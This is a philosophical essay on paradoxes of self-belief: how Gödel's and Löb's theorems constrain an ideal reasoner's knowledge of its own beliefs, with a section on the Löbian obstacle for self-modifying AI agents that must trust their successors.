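The agent described earlier thinks it has no beliefs, so it is wrong about having each belief it has, but a small change makes its errors much rarer. An ordinary truth is a true sentence that does not mention belief, and an ordinary falsehood is a false one. The ordinary truths include all the truths of arithmetic. Suppose the agent believes exactly the sentences that would be true if it believed the ordinary truths and nothing else. Like the earlier agent, it is closed, consistent and opinionated. It believes every ordinary truth X along with "I believe X", and for every ordinary falsehood X it believes "I do not believe X". It is therefore right about whether it believes each sentence that does not mention belief.

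This agent still makes mistakes about its beliefs about its beliefs. It believes "I believe that 2 + 2 = 4", but it also believes that it does not believe this sentence, because the sentence is not an ordinary truth. To remove such mistakes, we add to the ordinary truths all the truths about which ordinary sentences the agent believes, then the truths about which of *those* sentences it believes, and so on through every finite number of layers. We then have the agent believe exactly the sentences that would be true if its beliefs were this larger collection. It is now right about every sentence in the layers, including "I believe that I believe that I believe that 2 + 2 = 4". But β is not in any layer, because its truth depends on whether the agent believes β itself, and tracing this dependence never leads to an ordinary sentence.

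A closed and opinionated agent that believes enough arithmetic has infinitely many false beliefs about itself. For each number *n*, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence, and *n* = *n*". Since *n* = *n* is trivially true, the sentence is equivalent to the claim that the agent does not believe it. There is a different sentence like this for each number, and the theorem applies to all of them.

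Sentences that cause such trouble can also arise without arithmetic. Holliday and Pacuit give the example of the claim that Ann's strangest belief is that she does not take her strangest belief to be true. They show that, under standard game-theoretic assumptions about belief, Ann cannot believe this claim.

### Cook's transparency principles

In his Oxford University Press blog post on paradoxes of belief, Roy Cook sets out four "transparency principles", each describing a way an agent's views about its own beliefs might be reliable.

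| Principle | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| If you believe that you do not believe X, you do not believe X | Accuracy about non-belief |
| If you do not believe X, you believe that you do not believe X | Negative introspection |
| If you believe that you believe X, you believe X | Accuracy about belief |
| If you believe X, you believe that you believe X | Positive introspection |

Cook's first argument uses the sentence S, "It is not the case that I believe S", to derive a contradiction from the principle of accuracy about non-belief. The argument works only if I believe the principle as well as satisfy it.

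He leaves the argument against negative introspection to the reader, with the hint that it also requires consistency. It can go as follows. Suppose that I do not believe S. By negative introspection I believe that I do not believe S, so by closure I believe S. This contradicts the supposition, so I do believe S. I have now proved that I believe S, so I believe "I believe S". This step again requires me to believe the principle of negative introspection, because I used it in the proof. But S also implies "I do not believe S", so by closure I believe that as well, and my beliefs are inconsistent.

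Cook's conclusion that logic itself prevents us from being perfectly reliable about which beliefs we lack is too strong for an agent that does not believe in its own reliability. Suppose an agent believes exactly the sentences that would be true if it believed every sentence. This agent is closed, consistent and opinionated. It never believes a sentence of the form "I do not believe X", so it is never wrong when it denies having a belief. It errs about itself only by claiming beliefs that it does not have. Similarly, an agent that takes itself to have no beliefs satisfies negative introspection. Neither agent believes the principle that it satisfies.

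Cook's first argument does show that an agent can become unreliable by believing that it is reliable. Raymond Smullyan's puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) illustrates this with an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A native tells a visitor, "You will never believe that I'm a knight." The visitor is a good logician who is convinced that he never believes anything false. He reasons that if the native were a knave, the statement would be false, so he would come to believe that the native was a knight, and he would be right because he is never wrong. He therefore concludes that the native is a knight, but his believing this makes the statement false, so the native is a knave. Without his conviction that he is never wrong, he would have had no reason to conclude that the native was a knight.

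Rieger's own proposal has the same problem. He shows that the weakest logic that excludes all Moorean beliefs is the one that adds accuracy about non-belief to closure. The agents in this logic believe all of its theorems, including the accuracy principle. Rieger's language does not contain β, but if it did, the logic would be inconsistent, by Cook's argument. More generally, no consistent logic whose language contains β can have both the accuracy principle and the rule that agents believe its theorems.

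### Baumann on falsely believing that one believes

At world 1 the agent believes "I believe β" without believing β. Baumann (2017) argues in *If You Believe You Believe, You Believe* that nobody can do this. Suppose Jack thinks he believes that spiders are harmless. Baumann holds that Jack must then be aware of the question whether they are harmless, because understanding what a belief is requires seeing that it settles a question. Jack can answer yes, answer no or leave the question open. If he answers no, he thinks "I believe that spiders are harmless, but they are not". If he leaves it open, he thinks "I believe that spiders are harmless, but it is unsettled whether they are". Baumann argues that nobody can have either thought, because people cannot mistrust their own beliefs. Someone who sincerely claimed to have one would only show that he had not mastered the concept of belief. Jack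 must therefore answer yes, which means he believes that spiders are harmless.

The theorem gives a reason to doubt the premise that nobody can think "I believe X, but X is false". An agent that takes itself to believe β can prove in one step that β is false, and doing so does not suggest that it lacks the concept of belief. Smithies gives a more ordinary counterexample, in which a man knows from his long record of crashes that he is a bad driver, but also knows that he can't stop believing he is a good one. Baumann says of similar cases that the person is treating part of his mind as if it were someone else's. This is plausible for the driver, whose stubborn belief conflicts with his judgement, but the agent reaches its thought about β through logic, which requires no such division.

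Baumann's conclusion may still be true, because the theorem does not determine which kind of error the agent must make. His thesis does not cover false denials of belief, as when Jack laughs at the idea that his parents abandoned him when he was four, although he has a repressed belief that they did. The agents constructed above from the ordinary truths make only this kind of error, since they believe everything they take themselves to believe. A defender of error can therefore accept Baumann's thesis, but she must then say that a consistent, closed and opinionated agent believes β and denies that it does. She must also reject Caie's agent at both worlds, because at world 2 it falsely believes "I believe that β is false".

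Baumann's argument may also not apply to ideal agents. He assumes that to believe something, a person must have thought it at some time, consciously or unconsciously. On his view, someone who has never wondered whether wild zebras wear raincoats is only disposed to form the belief that they do not. An opinionated agent has infinitely many beliefs about its own beliefs, and an agent with a finite past could not have had a separate thought for each of them.

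### Smithies on self-knowledge as an ideal

Smithies' view conflicts more directly with the idea that an ideal reasoner can be wrong about its own beliefs. He holds that if you believe something, that fact is a reason to believe that you believe it, and that a reason of this kind can never mislead you. In his view, an ideally rational agent is therefore never mistaken or uncertain about its own beliefs, just as it never is about logic.

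Smithies recognises that people can have misleading evidence about their beliefs. For instance, a normally reliable psychiatrist might mix up her files and tell a patient that he has a repressed belief that he was adopted. Smithies says trusting her may be rational by non-ideal standards, which allow for human limitations, but is never rational by ideal ones.

The theorem challenges Smithies' premise that an ideal agent can respond perfectly both to the facts of logic and to the facts about its own beliefs. No agent whose language contains β can do both, even one without human limitations, so distinguishing ideal from non-ideal standards does not help defend the premise.

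Smithies' "finkish" evidence comes closer to an answer. Evidence is finkish if it disappears when someone tries to base a belief on it. Suppose rain is forecast, but I do not yet believe it will rain. My evidence supports "It will rain, but I do not believe that it will rain". But once I believe the forecast, I no longer have evidence that I lack the belief.

Evidence about β works similarly. On Smithies' account, an agent that does not believe β has a reason to believe "I do not believe β". If it forms this belief and draws the consequence, it comes to believe β and loses that reason. In the case of rain, I end up with coherent beliefs: that it will rain, and that I believe it will. The agent that has come to believe β instead has a new reason to believe "I believe β", and therefore to conclude that β is false. If it does so and gives up β, it returns to its original state.

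Smithies also defends the weaker thesis that if a rational agent has any attitude to the question whether it believes X, then it believes X exactly when it believes that it believes X. An agent that does not believe β can satisfy this by suspending judgement about whether it does. But it is then uncertain about its own beliefs, which Smithies' ideal forbids. He could also allow that rationality sometimes forbids an agent to believe what its evidence supports, but he regards such dilemmas as a last resort. Brouwer's *A Paradox of Rejection* (2014) argues that a self-referential proposition about rejecting creates a similar predicament, in which having any opinion about the proposition is rationally unacceptable and having none makes the agent cognitively imperfect in some other way.

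Someone who thinks an ideal reasoner can be wrong about its own beliefs can still keep much of what Smithies wants by limiting his ideal to sentences that do not mention belief, and to the layers of sentences built up from them. An agent can know exactly which of these sentences it believes while still believing all the consequences of its beliefs and settling every question about them.

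## The view that some questions about one's own beliefs should stay open

A closed agent that believes enough arithmetic will be wrong about β if it forms a view on whether it believes β, but it can avoid the error by forming no view. Closure and accuracy both restrict which beliefs an agent may combine, whereas opinionation requires it to have a view on every question about its own beliefs, whatever its grounds. Nobody expects an ideal reasoner to have a view on whether the number of stars is even. Someone who wants to drop opinionation can say that an agent may likewise leave a question about itself open when any answer it accepted would be false.

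The difficulty with this view is that questions about oneself usually seem easier than questions about stars. A woman who has no idea whether her neighbour is at home can still report at once that she does not believe he is. A reasoner would lose little by giving up such reports for a few strange sentences like β, but the best-known reasoner that leaves questions open gives up every such report.

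### A reasoner that believes the theorems of arithmetic

Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, consists of the axioms of Q and the principle of mathematical induction. For a reasoner that believes exactly its theorems, "I believe X" can be expressed by the arithmetical formula for "X is provable in Peano arithmetic". This reasoner is closed, because whatever follows from theorems is a theorem. It is accurate about its own beliefs because Peano arithmetic proves only truths, so if it proves that X is provable, X is provable. It also satisfies positive introspection, since any proof of X can be checked within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that X is provable.

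Because it is closed and accurate, this reasoner has no view on whether it believes β. It does not in fact believe β, so β is true, and an outsider can see this.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that this reasoner has no beliefs of the form "I do not believe X". The reasoner knows that everything follows from a contradiction, so for every sentence X it believes "if I believe that 0 ≠ 0, then I believe X". If it also believed "I do not believe X", it could infer "I do not believe that 0 ≠ 0". For this reasoner, that sentence expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which the theorem shows Peano arithmetic cannot prove. For example, the reasoner believes that 1 + 1 = 2, but has no view on whether it believes that 1 + 1 = 3. It satisfies all of Cook's four transparency principles except negative introspection, which it violates for every sentence it does not believe.

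The reasoner cannot believe that it is consistent, because it can reason about β as follows: "Suppose I believed β. Then I would believe that I believe it. I would also believe that I do not, because that follows from β. So if I am consistent, I do not believe β." If it believed that it was consistent, it would conclude that it did not believe β, and hence that β is true.

A reasoner may lose little by not believing that it is consistent. An inconsistent reasoner that believes all the consequences of its beliefs believes everything, including that it is consistent, so this belief is no evidence of consistency. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan compares relying on a system's proof of its own consistency to trusting a man because he claims always to be truthful. It is still strange that the reasoner cannot tell that it does not believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

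The reasoner also cannot notice that it is undecided about β without ceasing to be undecided. "I am undecided about β" includes "I do not believe β", from which β follows, so the reasoner would come to believe β. Its position is therefore not quite suspension of judgement in the ordinary sense, since a juror who suspends judgement can say that she has not made up her mind.

The reasoner can later settle some questions about its earlier beliefs. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* quotes a 1951 lecture in which Gödel argued that anyone who perceives some axioms to be correct also perceives that they are consistent, an insight that cannot be derived from the axioms. If the reasoner added the consistency of Peano arithmetic to its beliefs, it would know that it had not believed β before. But its new beliefs would form a stronger theory, and the second theorem applies to that theory too.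 The reasoner can repeat the step, even infinitely many times, and then continue from the combined result, but the consistency of its current beliefs always remains open.

### A reasoner with fewer open questions

The argument from "I believe β" to a contradiction uses the reasoner's belief that its beliefs are closed. A reasoner can have closed beliefs without believing that they are closed. Such a reasoner can be right about whether it believes each and every sentence that does not mention belief.

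We can build one in two levels. This time Bel is a new predicate, separate from the formula for provability. The first level contains the agent's ordinary beliefs, which we again take to be the theorems of Peano arithmetic. To form the second level, we add "I believe X" for every ordinary sentence X in the first level, and "I do not believe X" for every ordinary sentence X that is not. We then add everything that logically follows.

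The reports are true only if this last step adds no new ordinary beliefs. Suppose an ordinary sentence Y follows from the second level. Its proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many reports. Let *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ be the codes of the sentences believed according to these reports, and replace Bel(x) throughout the proof by "x is one of *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ". Each report becomes an elementary fact about whether a number is on the list. Y stays the same because it does not contain Bel. The result is a proof of Y from arithmetic alone, so Y was already in the first level.

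The agent is therefore closed and accurate, and it knows that it does not believe 1 + 1 = 3. It even believes that it does not believe 0 ≠ 0. It has no view on whether it believes β or any other sentence that mentions belief, because the reports do not cover such sentences.

We can also give the agent positive introspection. Whenever it believes X, we add "I believe X", whether or not X mentions belief, and we also add the claim that it has positive introspection. To check that this creates no new ordinary beliefs, we replace Bel(x) by "x is one of *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ, or x codes a sentence that mentions belief". Every added sentence then becomes a theorem of arithmetic. The agent now differs from the arithmetic reasoner in what it believes about closure. It believes that it is consistent, but it cannot conclude that it does not believe β, because as far as it can tell, it could believe β without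 believing what follows from β.

No program can list this agent's beliefs, since a list would let us decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic. But if we add "I do not believe X" only when X is an ordinary sentence that Peano arithmetic disproves, a program can list the resulting beliefs. The agent then knows that it does not believe that 1 + 1 = 3, but it has no view on whether it believes the sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves undecided.

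An ideal reasoner believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so not believing that it does is an odd limitation. But Löb's theorem shows that a reasoner that knows this about itself has to leave many more questions about its own beliefs open.

### Löb's theorem for belief

Löb's theorem applies to an agent that meets four conditions:

1. Its beliefs are closed and include enough arithmetic for the diagonal lemma.
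2. It satisfies positive introspection.
3. It believes that its beliefs are closed: for all X and Y, it believes "if I believe 'if X then Y', and I believe X, then I believe Y".
4. It believes that it satisfies positive introspection: for every X, it believes "if I believe X, then I believe that I believe X".

If such an agent believes "if I believe X, then X", it believes X.

*Forever Undecided* illustrates this with a man who visits the island of knights and knaves to take a cure. His doctor has told him that the cure will work if he believes it will. He sees no reason to expect to believe this, until a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." If the man meets the four conditions and believes that knights tell the truth and knaves do not, he will come to believe that the cure will work.

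By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence C that is provably equivalent to "if I believe C, then X", so the proof works without a native.

1. The agent believes "if C, then if I believe C, then X", which is half of the equivalence.
2. By positive introspection it believes that it believes this conditional. Since it also believes that its beliefs are closed, it believes "if I believe C, then I believe 'if I believe C, then X'".
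3. It believes "if I believe C, then I believe that I believe C", by condition 4.
4. From lines 2 and 3 and its belief in closure, it concludes "if I believe C, then I believe X".
5. By assumption it believes "if I believe X, then X", so it concludes "if I believe C, then X".
6. Line 5 is equivalent to C, so it believes C.
7. By positive introspection it believes "I believe C", and with line 5 it concludes X.

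*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the proof of Löb's theorem to Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" and seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument is valid because it replaces truth with provability.

The argument from Löb's theorem that rules out KD45 works for any sentence X, not only for a contradiction. If an agent of this kind believes "I do not believe X", it also believes X and, by positive introspection, "I believe X", so it is inconsistent. A consistent agent that meets the four conditions therefore never believes "I do not believe X", whatever X is. In particular, it cannot believe that it is consistent. The arithmetic reasoner's failure to settle such questions is thus typical of closed agents with positive introspection that know they have these traits.

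An exercise in the textbook shows that if the agent also believes in negative introspection, it believes that it is inconsistent. It believes "if I do not believe that 0 ≠ 0, then I believe that I do not believe it". It can also prove that if it believed that it does not believe that 0 ≠ 0, it would believe that 0 ≠ 0. It therefore concludes that it believes that 0 ≠ 0.

Some self-referential questions do have an answer for such an agent. Let H be a sentence equivalent to "I believe H", the counterpart of β without the "not". The agent believes H, so H is true, even though it seems that the agent could equally well not believe it. The equivalence gives the agent the belief "if I believe H, then H", and by Löb's theorem it therefore believes H.

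### Conceited and peculiar reasoners

Smullyan calls a reasoner accurate if it believes nothing false on any subject. He calls a reasoner conceited if it believes that it is accurate, that is, if for every X it believes "if I believe X, then X". A peculiar reasoner believes some sentence and also believes that it does not believe that sentence, so it has an omissive Moorean belief. Smullyan doubts that a person could be peculiar, but logic does not rule it out.

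He then asks what happens to reasoners that believe the biconditional about β and have various kinds of confidence in themselves.

| What the reasoner is like | What it believes about itself | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs are closed | It believes nothing false | It is peculiar |
| Its beliefs are closed, and if it believes "if X then Y", it believes "if I believe X, then I believe Y" | It is not peculiar | It is peculiar |
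| Its beliefs are closed, it believes that they are, and it has positive introspection | It is not peculiar | It is inconsistent |
| As in the row above, and it believes that it has positive introspection | It is consistent | It is inconsistent |

In the first row, the reasoner believes "if I believe β, then β". It also knows that if it believes β, then β is false. It concludes that it does not believe β, and therefore that β is true. Smullyan calls the second result "a bit sad", since it is much more reasonable to be confident that one is not peculiar than that one is never wrong.

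Richmond Thomason's 1980 theorem adds positive introspection to the first row. The conceited reasoner already believes β and "I do not believe β". With positive introspection, it also believes "I believe β", so its beliefs are inconsistent. Because they are also closed, it believes everything. Thomason concluded that an ideal believer of this kind cannot consistently believe even Robinson arithmetic. Richard Montague had proved a similar result about necessity and ideal knowledge in 1963. Thomason's theorem matters for KD45 because KD45 agents are conceited, as Rieger complained. The theorem does not require the agent to believe that its beliefs are closed, so the two-level agent with positive introspection must not be conceited either.

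A reasoner in the third row can believe that it is consistent, as long as it does not believe that it has positive introspection. We can construct one in stages. The first stage contains Peano arithmetic, the claims that the reasoner's beliefs are closed and consistent, and everything that follows from these. Each later stage adds "I believe X" for every X in the stage before, along with the consequences. The sentences at each stage are all true if we read "I believe" as referring to the beliefs at the previous stage, so no stage contains a contradiction. The reasoner that holds the beliefs from every stage has positive introspection and believes that it is consistent, and a program can list its beliefs.

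So a closed agent with positive introspection can consistently believe that it is consistent if it is unaware of either trait. *Forever Undecided* calls a belief system incomplete when there is some proposition such that the reasoner will never believe it or its negation. All the accurate agents in this section are incomplete, because they are undecided about β, but they differ greatly in how much else they leave open.

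### Reasoners whose beliefs are not closed

In a 2025 blog post, *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives a version of the argument that does not assume closure. He is responding to J.R. Lucas, who claimed in 1961 that the human mind can do things no machine can, because we can see that a machine's Gödel sentence is true. Schwarz objects that Lucas assumes we can reason coherently about our own mathematical beliefs.

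Schwarz replaces "I believe X" with the formula "X is deducible in Peano arithmetic from premises that I believe". Whatever is deducible from deducible sentences is itself deducible, so this formula behaves as if a person believed all the consequences of her beliefs, even if she misses most of them. He first supposes that her mathematical beliefs are consistent with Peano arithmetic and that a program can list them. Löb's theorem then implies that "0 = 1 is not deducible from my beliefs" is not deducible from her beliefs, so she does not believe it.

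He then replaces the assumption that her mind is mechanical with positive introspection. Suppose X is deducible from her beliefs A₁, …, Aₙ. By positive introspection she also believes "I believe A₁", …, "I believe Aₙ". Peano arithmetic can verify the deduction, so these beliefs about herself imply that X is deducible from what she believes. This gives the analogue of condition 4. Schwarz concludes that even someone whose mind is not mechanical cannot consistently believe that her beliefs are consistent if she is aware of what she believes.

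Both versions require her to know something about herself. In the first, she must be able to identify her beliefs with the output of a particular program. In the second, she must have positive introspection and believe that she has it. A program can list the beliefs of the agent built in stages, and that agent has positive introspection, but it knows neither of these things and consistently believes that it is consistent.

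In April 2026 a commenter on the post pointed out another gap. "My mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not a sentence of mathematics. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 could believe that their mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the long formal sentence about deducibility. The commenter added that an actual person has finitely many arithmetical beliefs, so we could write "x is one of my beliefs" as a list of their code numbers. On most ways of coding, the formal sentence has a larger code than any number it contains, so it cannot be on its own list. Schwarz conceded the gap. He still finds it odd that the formal sentence cannot even follow from what a person believes, and he suspects a real paradox. In the post he suggests that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, as he takes our concept of truth to be.

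### A machine that knows its own code

William Reinhardt showed that a machine cannot know both which program lists its beliefs and that everything it knows is true. Timothy Carlson later proved that a machine can know that its knowledge is true and that some program lists its beliefs, provided that it does not know which one. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) constructs the opposite case, a machine that knows exactly which program lists its beliefs but does not know that its knowledge is true.

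The construction starts from a list of axioms for each number *n*. Each list includes Peano arithmetic, closure, positive introspection and the claim "I know X if and only if program *n* lists X". The machine also knows each axiom. The claim about program *n* is false for most numbers, but by a theorem of Stephen Kleene's, there is a number *n* for which program *n* lists exactly what follows from the *n*th list of axioms. For that *n* the claim is true, and so is everything else the machine knows. The axioms leave out "if I know X, then X", although it holds for every X.

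Alexander's machine meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, so it never knows that it does not know a particular sentence. It knows which program lists the sentences it knows, but it cannot rule out that a sentence not yet listed will appear later.

Alexander also describes collections of machines in which a machine can trust other machines even though it cannot trust itself. Each machine knows the code of every other, and knows that whatever the machines below it in a certain ordering know is true. No machine can have an endless descending chain below it, at least if the machines know some basic facts about infinite ordinals.

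### The Löbian obstacle

This limit on self-trust became a problem in AI research when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered agents that build their own successors. In their 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they aimed for a "tiling" agent, which would approve a successor much like itself, which would approve another, and so on.

Suppose agent A builds agent B to achieve a goal, and B acts only after proving that its action will achieve it. A cannot foresee which actions B will find, so to approve B in advance, A has to accept "if B proves that an action achieves the goal, then it does" for every action. If B reasons with the same axioms as A, Löb's theorem implies that A can prove this only for actions that A can already prove achieve the goal. A can therefore give general approval only to a successor with weaker axioms, whose own successor would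 need weaker axioms still. This limit applies even if A and B are both perfectly reliable.

One response is to limit what the successor does. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. Another response, parametric polymorphism, has the agent reason with an unspecified number κ that drops by one with each successor. A LessWrong discussion, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, considers the worry that the chain of successors must end when some agent discovers that κ is too small. The reply is that no agent discovers anything about κ, so each can always build another.

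*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent A should hold its trust in its logic as a belief outside that logic, which A never has to prove. A commenter objected that the logic and this belief together are just a stronger system. A can then trust agents that use only the original logic, but not agents that share its extra belief, so it still cannot trust itself. The author replied that A needs to trust only the proofs of its successor B, which are in the original logic. This works for one generation, but B must also rely on the extra belief to approve its own successor, and A's trust does not extend to that.

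Other proposals weaken the idea of proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that revise their estimates in response to heuristic arguments, and suggests that Löb's theorem does not seem to prevent them from trusting themselves. If such an estimator learned of an argument for a quantity being large, it could raise its estimate before seeing the argument, then lower it if a better argument turned up. Researchers have also tried to build tiling agents that assign probabilities to sentences, and a post in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* collection is about why this is hard.

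Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each copy's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate, and they do. Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a bounded form of the theorem to show that copies of a similar program cooperate whenever the limit on their search is high enough.

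## The view that an ideal reasoner need not believe every consequence

An agent can settle every question about its own beliefs correctly if it does not have to believe everything that follows from them. It can then believe "I do not believe β" without believing β, even though β follows in one step. People often miss consequences of their beliefs, but an ideal reasoner could easily draw this inference, so anyone who defends this view has to explain why it should not.

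### A reasoner that declines to infer β

Such an agent is easy to build, starting with the theorems of Peano arithmetic in a language that also contains Bel. These theorems include the biconditional β ↔ ¬Bel(⌜β⌝) but not β itself, because β would be false if the agent believed every sentence, and arithmetic alone does not rule that out.

The next step goes through all sentences in order of their code numbers, as in the earlier construction, and adds the agent's true reports about what it believes and does not believe. For example, the agent believes "2 + 2 = 4", so the procedure adds "I believe that 2 + 2 = 4" and later "I believe that I believe that 2 + 2 = 4". The diagonal lemma produces β as a sentence beginning "there is a y such that". Because β does not have the form of a report, the procedure never adds it, and therefore adds "I do not believe β".

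The agent satisfies all four of Cook's transparency principles, and everything it believes is true, though it fails to believe β, which is also true. It believes every consequence of its beliefs that does not contain the word "believe". Replacing Bel with a finite list, as for the two-level agent, shows that any such consequence is already a theorem of arithmetic.

The agent misses some harmless consequences, such as "2 + 2 = 4, and I believe that 2 + 2 = 4". We could repair this one by adding the consequences of its reports about ordinary sentences before adding the other reports. But we cannot repair the gap at β, because an opinionated and accurate agent that believes the biconditional must refuse an inference there. It could instead believe both β and "I believe β", and refuse to infer "I do not believe β", but then its belief in β would be false.

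Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, distinguishes two ways of falling short of closure. A belief state is incomplete if the agent endorses some premises but not a sentence that follows from them, and incoherent if the agent endorses the premises but denies that sentence. Our agent is incomplete at β but not incoherent, since it says that it does not believe β and is not sure whether β is true. Some philosophers think that logic demands only that we avoid incoherence. *A Paradox of Rejection* mentions Greg Restall's proposal that one should not accept premises while rejecting what follows from them, which is much easier to obey than a rule to accept every consequence.

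### Whether the refusal can be rational

The agent has a proof of β from premises it is sure of, which would normally oblige it to believe β. But its evidence for β includes the fact that it does not believe β, so believing β would destroy that evidence, as with Smithies' finkish evidence. The title of Conee's *Evident, but rationally unacceptable* (1987) describes this situation. Caie (2011), in *Paradox and Belief*, reports Conee's view that evidence may lose its usual force when a person has it only as long as she does not respond to it.

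Caie turns the idea into a rule that an agent should believe a sentence if the agent's evidence would make it certain on the supposition that the agent believed it, rather than if the evidence makes it certain without that supposition. On the supposition that the agent believes β, β is false, so the rule does not require the agent to believe it. Caie's reason for the rule is that someone who wants true beliefs should care whether a sentence would be true if she believed it.

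Eder defends a similar condition, that the agent's total evidence must still support a proposition after the agent comes to believe it. She concludes that believing everything logically equivalent to one's rational beliefs is not an ideal. This would allow our agent to believe "I do not believe β" without believing β, although the two are equivalent given arithmetic. The agent can believe the first without making it false, whereas believing β would make β false.

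*Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* presents an argument against this view. Logicians can reach every consequence in first-order logic by a chain of simple steps, so if reason requires each simple step, it requires all the consequences. This argument challenges anyone who would excuse a reasoner only from long and difficult proofs. That excuse would not cover the step to β, which is as simple as any.

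Conee's idea suggests an exception: an agent must take a simple step only if its premises would still be true once the agent believed the conclusion. This exception does not affect mathematical reasoning, and it means the agent never has to infer β. Believing β makes it false, so premises that entail β could not all still be true once the agent believed it.

The exception is too narrow because it does not cover sentences such as "β and 0 = 0". The agent can believe this conjunction without believing β, and if it does, its premises stay true, so the rule requires it to believe the conjunction. It would then believe "β and 0 = 0" while remaining unsure about β, which is hard to regard as ideal reasoning. A defender could widen the exception to cover sentences from which β obviously follows. But given the biconditional, β also obviously follows from "I do not believe β", so she would have to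 explain why the agent may still believe that sentence. She could reply that β follows from the conjunction by logic alone, but follows from "I do not believe β" only with the help of the biconditional. It is unclear why this difference should matter to an agent that is certain of the biconditional.

Roy Sorensen's notion of a blindspot offers another defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* defines a blindspot as a consistent proposition toward which a particular person cannot have a particular attitude. For example, I cannot know that "I am a poet but do not know it" is true of me, though I can hope it is, and you can know it is. β is a blindspot for the agent's beliefs, but an outsider who monitors the agent can tell whether β is true. So a reasoner may fail to believe a truth because of its position rather than because it reasons badly.

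Sorensen's solution to the surprise test relies on giving up a premise, and this defence has no obvious premise to give up. A teacher announces a test on Monday, Wednesday or Friday, and says that the students will not know the day beforehand. If no test has taken place by Thursday, the announcement implies "The test is on Friday, but you do not know it", which the students cannot know. Sorensen argues that they then lose their knowledge of the announcement, even though they have forgotten nothing. Because they give up this premise, they can still believe every consequence of their remaining beliefs. Our agent's premises are a theorem of arithmetic and a correct report about itself, and neither looks like something it should give up.

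According to Caie, Sorensen would nevertheless give up the biconditional. An agent that believes it regards itself as an anti-expert about β, someone who believes β exactly when it is false. Sorensen, and later Andy Egan and Adam Elga, hold that nobody can rationally see themselves this way. Caie replies that the agent can prove the biconditional, so their advice amounts to ignoring evidence, which he calls "ostrich rationality". An agent that followed the advice and believed the axioms of arithmetic would still not believe every consequence of its beliefs, because the biconditional follows from those axioms.

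A defender might instead admit that the refusal is a fault but say that every alternative is worse. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that our epistemic ideals conflict when an agent with limited information considers whether it is perfect. If ideals can conflict, closure can still be an ideal even though the agent does best to fall short of it at β.

### Sentences that name themselves

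The agent can refuse the inference because β and "I do not believe β" are different sentences. Suppose we add a name *b* to the language and stipulate that it refers to the sentence ¬Bel(*b*). Then *b* is literally the sentence "I do not believe *b*". An opinionated agent has two options:

- It believes "I do not believe *b*". That sentence is *b*, so the agent believes *b*, and its report is false.
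- It believes "I believe *b*". If it does not believe *b*, this report is false. If it does believe *b*, it thereby believes "I do not believe *b*", which is false.

The agent draws no inference in either case, and it needs no arithmetic. In a language with such names, opinionation and accuracy conflict even without closure. The procedure we used to build our agent fails here, because to decide whether to add *b* to the agent's beliefs, we would already need to know whether the agent believes it.

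Caie makes the same point about propositions, using sentence (∗): "Alpha doesn't believe the proposition expressed by (∗)". If Alpha has perfect introspection and does not believe this proposition, it believes that it does not, and so believes the proposition after all. Caie concludes that weakening the rule about evidence does not solve the problem. The idea behind the weaker rule also suggests that an agent must never believe something that would certainly be false if the agent believed it, and Alpha cannot avoid believing such a thing.

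Caie uses an example to argue that (∗) expresses a proposition, which one might doubt. Suppose someone has written a single sentence on the blackboard in room 301, to the effect that whatever the sentence on that blackboard expresses is untrue. John has not seen it and thinks the sentence there is "2 + 2 = 5". He can believe that whatever the sentence on that blackboard expresses is untrue. Those words therefore express something a person can believe, even when they are written on that blackboard.

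Brouwer's proposition R, "I reject R", gives a similar result for rejection. His agent accepts that it has each attitude it has, and rejects any claim that it has an attitude it lacks. If it accepts that it rejects something, it does reject it. Suppose it accepts R. Then it accepts that it rejects R, so it also rejects R. If it rejects R, it accepts that it rejects R, and so accepts R. If it does neither, it rejects the claim that it rejects R, but that claim is R, so it does reject R. *A Paradox of Rejection* concludes that even an ideal agent must have some cognitive shortcoming. The argument does not assume that the agent believes the consequences of its beliefs.

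Even without names like *b*, the refusal is impossible if believing a sentence is the same as believing any equivalent sentence. Stalnaker identifies what a person believes with a set of possible worlds. Arithmetic is true in every world, so β and "I do not believe β" are true in the same worlds, and believing one is believing the other. The proof that the three conditions conflict needs only the steps between these two sentences, so it still works.

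Stalnaker's explanation of how people miss consequences does not work for β. He divides a person's beliefs into fragments, and she can fail to combine premises from different fragments. But on his account the biconditional rules out no possible worlds, so there is no second premise to keep apart from "I do not believe β". Any fragment that contains that belief also contains β.

This view therefore requires beliefs to differ when the sentences that express them differ. Parikh accepts this, noting that someone may agree that Hesperus is bright this evening but disagree that Phosphorus is, although both are names for Venus.

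### What deduction adds

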